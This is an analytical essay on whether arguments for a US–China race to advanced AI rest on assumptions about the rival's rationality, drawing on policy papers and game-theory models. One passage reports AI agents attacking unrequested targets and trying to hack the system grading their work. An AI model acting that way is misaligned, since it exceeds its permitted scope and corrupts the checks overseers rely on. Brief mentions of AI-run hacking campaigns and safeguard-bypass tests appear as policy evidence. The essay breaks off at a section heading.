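# Assumptions about rivals' rationality in arguments for racing to advanced AI

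## The argument for racing and what it assumes about the rival

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and American politicians and executives often describe them as being in a race. Racing means making it the main aim of AI policy to develop AI faster than a rival, and accepting less safety or a lower chance of agreement as a result. The usual goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as capable as the most competent people in every kind of mental work. A further stage is superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Advocates of racing fear what would happen to the country that comes second, while opponents fear that haste will cause accidents or a war. Much of their disagreement is about what China's leaders want, how they make decisions and whether they would keep a promise.

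The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), who oppose racing, define it more strictly in *Against racing to AGI*. On their definition, a country races if it makes decisions about the most advanced AI mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. Such a country avoids rules and voluntary limits that might slow its own developers, and it tries to slow its competitors.

### From a commission's report to government policy

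The argument for racing got its best-known official form in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a panel that advises Congress. The first recommendation in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), approved by all twelve commissioners, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The commissioners wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a defence rating that would give the project national priority. By February 2025, Axios (2025) described a broad bipartisan appetite to outcompete China. In July, the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) under the motto "Winning the Race". The plan proposed to remove regulation at home and deny advanced chips to adversaries, though it also asked for research on making AI systems easier to understand and control.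 In September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called on developers to slow down, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. President Trump replied two days later that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also cast the appeal as a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that a moratorium would cost the country its edge over China (Reuters, cited in Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

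### The premises

The argument for racing has four premises and a conclusion. Two of the premises concern the rival's mind.

1. Powerful AI is near.
2. Whoever has it first may gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. The rival would use that advantage badly. (*Rival's mind*)
4. The rival will not stop. (*Rival's mind*)
5. Therefore one's own country should speed up.

The list follows the four assumptions that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find behind most calls to race, except that their last assumption is only that some other actor is racing or is likely to. The difference matters because a rival that is racing now might still stop.

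The claim that powerful AI is near is a forecast about technology, and its truth does not depend on who the rival is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that many people now expect AGI within a decade and a few think it has already arrived.

The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where it means a lead large enough for "complete world domination". The writer Dan Wang, quoted by Sam Roggeveen in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, describes two routes to it. AI might cripple an adversary's military command through cyberattack, or it might keep improving itself until the laboratory or state that controls it has a scientific lead nobody can close. Wang doubts that either advantage would last, because Chinese laboratories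 follow American ones closely and the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb.

Recent history gives that doubt some support. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) note in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and said little about its methods, yet the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the size of the lead matters. On a numbered scale of AI capability, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Advocates of racing can answer that AI which speeds up AI research could turn a lead of months into a very large one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that possibility for the sake of argument, but reply that such a fast process would also raise the chance that nobody, including the leader, stays in control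 of the systems.

On this view, a contest is a race only if it ends in a decisive advantage. People don't speak of a GDP race, because GDP has no finishing line and a country that falls behind may catch up. Roggeveen also considers who the rival is. The Second World War would have gone differently if Nazi Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first, but it is less clear that coming second mattered so much in the Cold War. How much it matters to be first therefore depends partly on how deadly the rivalry already is.

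The claim that the rival would use its advantage badly has a moral version and a self-interested one. In the moral version, the whole world would be worse off under Chinese domination than under American domination, because an authoritarian state would abolish free elections and make its control over people permanent. Vice President Vance, quoted by Arbel and Tokson, expressed a similar worry that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." The self-interested version requires only the assumption that any opposing state with the power to dominate is a grave threat, whatever its ideology. A Chinese official can therefore make the same argument about an American lead without believing that Americans are evil or irrational.

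The argument depends mostly on the claim that the rival will not stop, which can be read in at least three ways. China might be racing already. It might race if the United States paused alone, but accept limits that applied to both sides and that each could check. Or it might race whatever anyone else did. Only this last reading rules out both an agreement and deterrence, which means keeping someone from acting by making them expect to lose more than they would gain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on how to treat a rival certain to race no matter what, because they think the case is unrealistic. They argue that one country's restraint weakens the other's reasons to hurry, and that a country that is not racing can still use threats and offers to influence one that is.

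Arbel and Tokson's reply draws on the security dilemma, in which one state's measures for its own safety make another less safe. The other state arms in response, the first takes this as proof of hostility, and both end up worse off. Arbel and Tokson think that talk of an AI race produces this dilemma, since each government's investment looks like aggressive intent to the other. Vocabulary may make the problem worse. Commenting on the Action Plan in *Noteworthy* (2025), published by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Vivek Chilukuri saw a tension between calling publicly for "dominance" and wanting allies to build on American technology. Chilukuri wrote that foreign capitals already worry about their dependence on American cloud providers. If "dominance" adds to that worry among allies, Beijing is unlikely to interpret the word more favorably.

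Even proposals for restraint can look hostile to China. The Chinese experts Qi quoted saw both the plan to slow down and the refusal to slow down as ways of containing China. They spoke in *Global Times*, a state newspaper, so their remarks are better evidence of the official line than of what Chinese leaders privately believe. Still, if a security dilemma is at work, China's speeding up would reveal little about its aims, because states that want to dominate and states that fear domination would both speed up.

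Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the danger of coming second is greater than the danger that haste adds. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, made this comparison openly in remarks on military AI, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people intend. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that haste adds the greater danger, because racing increases several independent dangers at once, including nuclear instability and AI systems that escape human control.

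Some people also want faster AI development for reasons unrelated to China. It could bring cures and economic growth sooner, and safety researchers may need advanced systems to study. Findings about China cannot confirm or refute these reasons.

### Four claims about the rival

People who say that a rival will not stop often support this by describing its character. They tend to conflate the claims that the rival is irrational, that it is unpredictable, that it is expansionist and that it will cheat.

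Instrumental rationality means choosing actions that serve one's own goals, given one's own beliefs. A ruler with cruel aims can be rational, and so can one who acts sensibly on false information. An irrational rival acts against its own goals, given what it believes. An unpredictable rival makes choices that outsiders cannot forecast, perhaps only because it keeps secrets. An expansionist rival wants more power or territory even when it is secure, unlike a security seeker, which arms mainly because it fears others. A rival that cheats breaks its agreements when it sees a benefit in doing so.

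Each description can be true of someone while the other three are false. Suppose two households each own half of a shared drive and have agreed to shut the gate at night.

A rival can be irrational, unpredictable, expansionist or prone to cheating without having any of the other three traits, as the example of neighbours who share a drive shows. An irrational neighbour hates scratches on the car, knows that the hawthorn causes them and has plenty of room elsewhere, yet parks under it every evening. This neighbour is predictable, wants no more of the drive and always shuts the gate. An unpredictable neighbour might be a nurse on changing shifts who shows nobody the roster. The car seems to come and go at random, but every trip has a good reason, and the nurse is content with half the drive and careful about the gate. An expansionist neighbour wants the whole drive, but not from fear of losing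 half of it. This neighbour makes a shrewd offer for the rest every January, stays on the proper side and shuts the gate. A neighbour who cheats finds the latch stiff and leaves the gate open whenever the other family is away. The habit is predictable and saves trouble, and this neighbour doesn't want anyone else's land.

Each of these neighbours needs a different response. Checking the roster would explain the nurse's behaviour, and a camera on the gate would deal with the cheat, but neither would help with the hawthorn. In AI policy, the camera's counterpart is verification, which means checking whether a party is complying with an agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want to combine it with enforcement, which penalises violations, so that cooperation need not rely on trust. An expansionist rival would more plausibly misuse a decisive advantage, but it might or might not stop if stopping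 served its interests better than continuing. Irrationality is the trait that casts doubt on deterrence itself, because a threat works through the target's own weighing of harms and benefits.

Some of the descriptions also conflict. If nobody can forecast what China will do, nobody can be sure that it will refuse to stop or that it will cheat. A speaker who credits China's leaders with a long and patient plan for expansion cannot easily also call them irrational.

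The USCC's commissioners drew on versions of all four in 2024. They attributed to China a "goal of displacing the United States as the leading global power" and a "blatant disregard for global norms and international agreements". They asked for an intelligence assessment of how far China's growing lack of transparency makes it harder to spot preparations for conflict. They came closest to alleging irrationality when they warned that China's leader, Xi Jinping, had gained so much personal authority that miscalculation was more likely and hardly anyone could talk him out of a catastrophic step. However, miscalculation is a mistake about facts or odds, and a rational leader can make it if subordinates are afraid to bring bad news. Elsewhere in the same introduction, the commissioners wrote that Xi "clearly has calculated" which policies will tighten the Party's grip.

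The USCC also gave two motives for China's spending on AI and other new technologies. One is the ambition to become a superpower, which fits an expansionist. The other is a desire for self-sufficiency in a world that China's leaders see as increasingly hostile, and a security seeker would also want self-sufficiency. The recommendation to race does not distinguish between these motives.

In its 2025 Action Plan, the White House made a simpler argument, that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap broad economic and military benefits. That reasoning would apply even to a rational, secure and honest competitor, so evidence of Chinese irrationality or bad faith barely affects it. It is a good reason to want to be ahead but a much weaker reason to give up safety for speed, because a country that came second could recover unless the benefits amounted to a decisive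 strategic advantage. Washington has not always acted as if it were in a race for survival. By the time Rendall and colleagues wrote, it had repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and had allowed Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, to ship its H200 model to China under certain conditions.

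## The case for keeping ahead of a hostile rival

Some of the most developed arguments for an American lead come from people who build AI. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner from its Superalignment team in April 2024, after he had raised concerns about security, according to a course guide from Aalborg University. He set out his view of China that year in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, submitted *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025) to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025. In May 2026 the company published *2028* (Anthropic, 2026), a paper that contrasts a future in which democracies lead with one in which China has caught up. Amodei, its chief executive, has also written *Policy on the AI Exponential*, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026)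 and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026).

The argument starts from the power AI could confer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei imagines AI equivalent to 100 million geniuses in a data centre, with ten million each working on military strategy, drone manufacture and weapons design. A country three years behind, he writes, could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War. AI could also make tyranny last. Dictators have always depended on other people to carry out surveillance and arrests, and Anthropic argues that AI may end that dependence. On this account, a Chinese lead would be dangerous even if China's leaders were sober and careful, because they could control their own population indefinitely and coerce everyone else.

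The table compares the authors' claims about China, their evidence and their policies. "CCP" is the Chinese Communist Party.

| Text | What China wants or would do | Evidence | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Authoritarian powers with superintelligence would threaten the free world's survival | The Gulf War, as an example of a technological edge; China's ability to compete in computing power and algorithms | Keep a healthy lead and protect AGI research from theft |
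| Chhabra, December 2025 | The CCP seeks "run-the-table dominance" in critical technologies | Xi's speeches, Xinjiang, an AI-run hacking campaign | Tighter controls on chips, chipmaking tools and remote access; common standards among allies |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | The CCP wants to lead in AI and uses it for repression and military power | Xinjiang, hacking, military use of Chinese models, weak safety testing | A lead of 12 to 24 months, through chip controls and exports of American AI; safety talks |
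| Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Repressive regimes could use AI to make their rule permanent | Mainly reasoning about what powerful AI could do | A coalition of democracies that shares chips and denies them to adversaries |
| Amodei, September and November 2026 | A China in the lead would run alignment risks and could dominate democracies militarily | Recent accidents and faster progress, as reasons to slow down | Slower development, coordination with China, continued export controls |

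Chhabra's testimony, *2028* and *Policy on the AI Exponential* never call Beijing irrational. Chhabra describes a government planning to make China independent of foreign inputs and other countries dependent on Chinese products, a strategy called "dual circulation". He also quotes Xi telling the Politburo in April 2025 to "face up to the gap" in basic theory and core technologies. It is instrumentally rational for a leader to admit a weakness to his colleagues and spend money to correct it.

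Two of the texts even depend on Beijing being rational, because deterrence works only if China's leaders weigh costs. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage in AI to be "a powerful deterrent to aggression". Chhabra worries that American deterrence will lack credibility if the country could run out of munitions within weeks. Politicians who put the danger more bluntly also tend to describe consequences. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, called China getting ahead the biggest risk in AI (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September he added that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026), and neither remark depends on China being irrational.

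The premises that matter are therefore about aims and trust. On trust, Anthropic's main evidence is that Chinese laboratories evade American controls. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China. Anthropic also accuses Chinese laboratories of using thousands of fraudulent accounts for distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. These practices show that controls can be evaded and that Chinese companies benefit when they are, which anyone designing inspections should take into account. They are weaker evidence about whether Beijing would keep a treaty, because China never agreed to American export law.

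Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it competes with the laboratories it wants to restrict. But it gave up revenue in September 2025 by barring majority Chinese-owned companies from using its models.

### From repression at home to domination abroad

The evidence of repression is the strongest part of the case. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications to control ethnic minorities. The case also depends on an inference from how the CCP treats people in China to how it would treat people elsewhere.

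Chhabra bases that step on ideology. He quotes John Garnaut, a former adviser to the Australian government, who said in 2017 that "Xi's project of total ideological control does not stop at China's borders". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, based it on the technology, testifying to the House of Representatives that AI from authoritarian nations would be "imbued with authoritarianism" whatever its engineers preferred (Clark, 2025). *China’s Threat to Global Democracy*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, gives insecurity as the motive. In its account, China's rulers feel endangered in a world led by a liberal power, so they want an order in which their form of government is "not just protected but privileged".

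These explanations describe different rivals. A party with a mission to spread its ideology would be expansionist. A party that undermines democracies because it fears them is closer to a security seeker, although its behaviour may be just as unpleasant for its neighbours. The difference affects policy because, if fear drives Beijing, a coalition of democracies with a commanding lead in AI would give it more to fear. Clark's claim, which concerns neither motive, implies that Chinese products could spread censorship through ordinary sales, and a country can refuse to buy a product more easily than it can resist an army.

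Repression at home is, by itself, a poor guide to a government's ambitions abroad. Enver Hoxha's Albania was among the most repressive states in Europe, but it spent decades isolating itself. Britain and France extended the vote at home in the nineteenth century while they conquered colonies abroad. Repression does show that a government will use force on people who cannot resist it. That removes one reason to expect restraint, but it doesn't mean the government wants to conquer other countries.

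The other evidence is more directly about foreign policy, but much of it would look the same if China were mainly defending itself. Chhabra reports that in September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign, which it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The campaign is strong evidence of hostility and of what AI can already do for an attacker, but it was espionage, which states use for defence as well as for conquest.

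Military use of AI is similarly ambiguous. Anthropic reports that China's armed forces are buying commercial models, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and that Chinese strategists hope to surpass the American military. But Chhabra recommends that the American military adopt AI as quickly as it can, and nobody would take that alone as proof that the United States wants to dominate the world. China's sale of surveillance technology to other autocrats is stronger evidence of such an aim, because it strengthens authoritarian rule outside China. Even so, selling technology to willing buyers falls well short of subduing other countries.

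The inference is stronger when it rests on what restrains the CCP rather than on a claim about its motives. No court, election or free press can stop the CCP at home, so the only restraint left is other powerful states, which can stop it abroad. A decisive strategic advantage would remove that restraint, and nobody can be sure what Xi or his successors would then do. This version requires only some chance of bad intentions, now or later, and an outcome that would be very hard to reverse.

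Amodei fears that AI will become too capable to entrust fully to any government or company, and he wants democracies to ban fully autonomous weapons at home. Someone who accepts this reasoning has grounds to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, provided American institutions hold, but also to worry about any lead large enough to allow domination.

### What the lead would consist of

Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but disputes the reasoning that follows. In *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he calls Amodei's case an "incomplete link chain": China is authoritarian, China might lead in AI, and therefore China could dominate democracies by force. He asks what the lead would be in. The United States could have the best model for mathematics while China had more AI in its factories,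 or one side could lead in cyberattack and the other in robotics. A country with a high benchmark score still needs minerals, components, energy, factories and trained units to build and use drones. Only an advantage that survives the other side's countermeasures would change what one country can do to another.

Anthropic answers part of this. *2028* divides the competition into model intelligence, adoption at home, distribution abroad and political stability during the economic transition. Anthropic ranks intelligence first but accepts that China could win with slightly weaker models if it adopted them faster and sold them more cheaply. It also describes a concrete gap of the kind Bauschard asks for. Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released to selected partners in April 2026, can find software vulnerabilities and chain them into attacks without human help. Anthropic argues that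 if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the CCP could have used it against American infrastructure before defenders had anything comparable.

Bauschard's point about factories also supports arguments on both sides. Chhabra says China's manufacturing and defence industries are more than twice the size of America's, and its shipbuilding capacity is more than 200 times as large. If the two countries had equally good models, China could turn them into weapons faster, so the United States might need better models to stay level. But the same figures suggest that a modest lead in models would not give the United States control of events. The comparison with medieval swordsmen assumes a gap of about three years, while Anthropic's own target is one to two years.

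Bauschard also sees a contradiction in Amodei's position. Amodei warns that advanced AI might escape human control, yet assumes that the same AI would obey the Chinese state. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei mostly avoids this problem by treating loss of control and successful control as separate routes to disaster. He says that Chinese projects would run alignment risks and that, "even if they avoid those risks", they could dominate democracies militarily. He still needs to explain why American companies would be more likely to keep control if they were also hurrying, and his proposal to slow down is largely an answer to that.

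Bauschard's warning about Chinese reactions is harder to answer. In a 2025 report he cites, FP Analytics says Beijing might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI projects if it believed that American companies were close to AGI. China's leaders might fear that an overwhelming American lead would end their chance to act. Acting on that fear could be rational, since waiting would leave them weaker. Anthropic expects a large lead to deter aggression, but that expectation applies mainly to the period after the lead exists, not to the months before.

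### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Anthropic also argues that a lead over China would reduce the pressure to neglect safety, even if China has no plan to dominate anyone. When two countries are level, it says, companies feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. The company adds that Chinese laboratories are less careful than American ones. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by 2025. In an American government test that used a common method of getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

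Those figures support preferring American developers when the concern is misuse. They are less relevant to loss of control, where American companies have had serious failures. In September, Amodei described an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading their work. Similar but milder incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic. American laboratories were ahead of China throughout, but they were also competing with each other, and a lead over China does not reduce that competition.

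Amodei proposes using the lead to develop AI more cautiously. First, each company would give outside evaluators employee-like access, a step Anthropic took on its own. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with help from governments because some of that coordination is legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek whatever agreement is possible with authoritarian ones, taking into account the problem of verifying compliance. The steps need not happen strictly in that order.

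According to Bauschard's summary of the essay, Amodei thinks that until China agrees to slow down, democracies can slow only by the length of their lead. If they slow more, Chinese projects could overtake them. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated, with some uncertainty, that American systems were at least several months ahead. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. A lead of several months would not allow that much delay, but the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants would. The chip controls in *2028* can therefore support the slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

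A country that delays development to make its systems safer uses up its lead. Suppose the United States is 18 months ahead and uses 15 of them for safety work. It is then three months ahead, and Anthropic's second scenario describes a gap of a few months as neck-and-neck. Most of the military advantage and the relief from pressure would be gone. Chip controls might rebuild the lead during the slowdown, if they work as well as Anthropic expects. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce only 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Theft could eliminate the lead much faster than safety work would. *Summary of Situational Awareness* reports Aschenbrenner's view that American safety work would hardly matter if someone stole the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, because the thief could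 run the system without the precautions.

Hard-liners reject using the lead to slow down. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with Trump that winning in AI is what counts. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, takes a middle position in which Washington can slow down if it makes a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint in return. Amodei is closer to this position than to a general pause. In November, he called stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that he would support a pause only if it were global, verifiable and included China.

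Anthropic's paper also differs from the cruder case for racing. The company expects a continuing contest and warns that the word "race" suggests a finish line. But it also argues that more computing power produces better algorithms, which produce a durable lead, and that the chance to secure one may not last. A lead that keeps growing by itself would have much the same effect as a finish line.

### Whether a lead improves the terms of an agreement

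Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks they will go best while the United States has a large advantage. The reasoning is that, as in ordinary bargaining, each side compares an offer with what it will get if the talks fail. If failure means falling further behind, China should accept terms it would otherwise refuse.

A lead also makes agreement harder. The country in front has less reason to accept limits because it expects to do well without them, and the country behind has to consider whether the leader will still honour the bargain once it is too strong to punish. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. It still holds that Washington should be prepared to threaten to throttle China to get a deal that binds both sides.

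Salib, then, sees pressure as something to trade away. Chhabra and Amodei, both of Anthropic, are less willing to do that. Chhabra says the main question for American policy is how to keep China behind "for as long as possible", and his four recommendations do not include talks with Beijing. Amodei wants to coordinate with China while the United States maintains export controls. If the controls stay and democracies slow down only as much as their lead allows, Beijing would be promising to remain second. In return, China would get a lower risk of a catastrophic accident, which any government would value, but Salib predicts that this would not be enough.

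Amodei's coalition of democracies raises a similar problem. He hopes that the whole world will eventually join, but members would have to reject the use of AI for repression, and the coalition would "contain and outcompete" regimes that remained committed to it. To join, the CCP would have to give up methods it uses to stay in power. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* adds that an engineered disease or an out-of-control AI system would harm members and outsiders alike.

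In the September essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. In their first public response, Chinese officials dismissed the plan as a Cold War script, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. But the two governments have cooperated to some extent while the United States was ahead and its chip controls were in force. Amodei welcomed White House steps that autumn to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A limit on development would require much more of both sides than a hotline, which doesn't require either to give up any capability. Amodei considers outside evaluators inside AI companies the key to verifying any promise to slow down, so Beijing would probably have to let inspectors into its laboratories while Washington was still denying those laboratories chips.

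## Racing or restraint between two rational rivals

Two governments that both prefer a slower pace of AI development could still end up racing if each expects to do better by speeding up, whatever the other does. This can happen even if neither is hostile, reckless or badly informed. Showing that China's leaders are sensible therefore doesn't rebut this argument for racing, because that is already one of its premises.

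### Why a rational country might race

The usual model for this situation is the prisoner's dilemma, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation. In the game, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both betray. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for racing in this form before arguing against it. The numbers show how much each country values an outcome.

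| | Country B holds back | Country B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A holds back** | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Country A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 2 each |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning the better choice whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. A promise to hold back would not help by itself, since each country would gain by breaking it and would expect the other to do so.

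Countries with different motives can have the same payoffs and so face the same dilemma. An expansionist might value winning alone because it wants to dominate others, and a security seeker because it would then feel safe from them.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum chose their numbers to show an order of preference and warn against reading more into them. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out when that order would arise. In their model, each of two countries chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one without knowing the other's choice, and one of them reaches AGI first. The first country gets a payoff of A and the second gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is less than half. Whenever at least one country accelerates,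 both payoffs fall by c to reflect the added risk of a catastrophe such as losing control of AGI or a war between great powers.

Accelerating is the better choice whatever the other side does if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side is the benefit of accelerating, which is the change in a country's chance of coming first multiplied by how much better it is to come first than second. Suppose that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a cautious country facing an accelerating one has a 25 per cent chance of coming first. The benefit is then 0.25 × 80, or 20. The next table gives a country's expected payoff for one value of c below 20 and one above.

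| Own pace | Rival's pace | Payoff if c is 10 | Payoff if c is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated | Baseline | 70 | 50 |
| Baseline | Baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 50 | 30 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 30 | 10 |

When the cost is 10, a country gets 70 instead of 60 by accelerating against a cautious rival, and 50 instead of 30 by accelerating against a fast one. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When the cost is 30, accelerating against a cautious rival brings 50 instead of 60, so two cautious countries have no reason to change. But a country whose rival accelerates still gets 30 instead of 10 by accelerating too. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. Mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable, and the result depends on what each country expects the other to do.

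The same payoffs determine how much trust restraint requires. With a loss of 30, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same, a threshold found by dividing the benefit of 20 by the loss of 30. If the loss were 100, a chance of more than one-fifth would be enough. A greater shared danger therefore makes restraint possible between countries that trust each other less.

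Governments can also change course as AI develops, so Abraham and colleagues add a version with many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, both countries earn returns from ordinary progress in AI. Suppose again that the cost is 10, and that each country picks one pace and keeps to it. If AGI has an even chance of arriving in each round, mutual caution is stable only if it earns each country at least 10 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is one in ten, the difference need only be a little over 1. If countries can retaliate, each has a further reason for caution, because accelerating may provoke its rival to accelerate permanently.

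The belief that AGI is near, the first premise of the argument for racing, thus also makes restraint harder to sustain. If AGI is near, there is less time for caution to bring benefits and for retaliation to do harm. It is also doubtful that caution brings more benefit than racing in the meantime, since AI companies win customers by releasing better models sooner.

### When a shared catastrophe does not deter

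Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race to AGI has begun, even a very large danger would not make both countries stop. In this model, each country chooses between deploying AGI first and letting its rival do so. If the system is safe, the country that deploys first gets nearly all the benefit. If it is not, both countries suffer the same ruin. The harm from ruin is therefore the same under either option, so it does not affect the choice.

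Suppose the leader deploys a system that costs 8 to deploy and has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. If it is safe, the leader gains 20 and the follower gains nothing. If it fails, each country loses 100. The leader's expected result is 0.8 × 20, minus 0.2 × 100, minus 8, or −12. The follower has no deployment cost, but it has the same 20 per cent chance of losing 100, so its expected result is −20. A rational country would therefore rather deploy than come second, even though its expected result from deploying is a loss.

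Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region". In the example it runs from 10 to 35, but if each country lost 1,000 in a catastrophe instead of 100, it would run from 10 to 260. A greater danger makes racing worse for both countries without making either less willing to race. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear stand-off, in which a state that does not strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war is a stronger reason to wait. Waiting does not protect a country in this way from a rival's unsafe AI.

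The result depends on leaving out a third possibility, that neither country deploys. In the example, that would be worth 0 to each, better than either −12 or −20. Tan deliberately leaves it out, treating the rival's acceleration as a given, and contrasts this with the model by Abraham and colleagues, in which countries choose before the race starts. But in both models, a country does better by accelerating once its rival is racing. In the earlier table, it gains 20 by doing so, whether the shared cost is 10 or 30. The suicide region therefore shows how bad a race between rational states could become, but it is not evidence that the rival will race.

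The size of the catastrophe matters again if a country thinks its rival is more careless, and the people most afraid of a catastrophe then have the strongest reason to race. If the rival's system in the example had only a 70 per cent chance of being safe, deploying first would reduce the chance of ruin by 10 percentage points, which is worth another 10. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". Anthropic's argument that Chinese laboratories test their models less carefully could support such a calculation. Chinese officials could make the same calculation about American companies, and each side would then hurry to protect the world from the other.

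Tan's preferred remedies change the payoffs. One is to promise the country that comes second a share of the benefits, so that it has less to fear from losing. In the example, the share would have to be about 42 per cent to stop a country from deploying before deployment was worthwhile for the two countries together. Inspections would help while both were far from AGI, but near the end they might backfire, because a country that learned its rival was about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

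### Whether a faster race would be safer

In both models, haste adds to the danger. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that haste could reduce the danger. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got or what they intend. Missiles can be seen and counted, but progress in AI is hidden in data, code and private computing centres. A government that cannot see what its rival has may assume the worst and act too soon. Kreps's example is 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

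Faster development would shorten this period. Kreps also expects AGI itself to reduce misunderstandings, because governments could use it to simulate how an opponent would react to a blockade or sanctions. The argument requires enough openness for governments and companies to follow each other's progress, for example through published test results and information about computing power. Kreps accepts that this creates a prisoner's dilemma of its own, since a country that discloses its progress could lose out to one that conceals it.

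This argument better supports both countries moving quickly and openly than either trying to win. A country that wants to stay ahead has good reason to hide what it knows, which prolongs the uncertainty that worries Kreps. The Cold War example also supports the argument less than it seems to, because the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949 and the most dangerous crisis, over Cuba, came 13 years after both sides had the weapon. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it is much closer, moving quickly would save less time.

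In the same collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that competition is already making developers less careful. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did so. Companies gave outside testers days or weeks with new models, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage accepts that better-organised testing explains some of the difference. Governments may behave differently from companies, but the policies fit a coordination game, in which each party is willing to be careful as long as the others are.

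### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma

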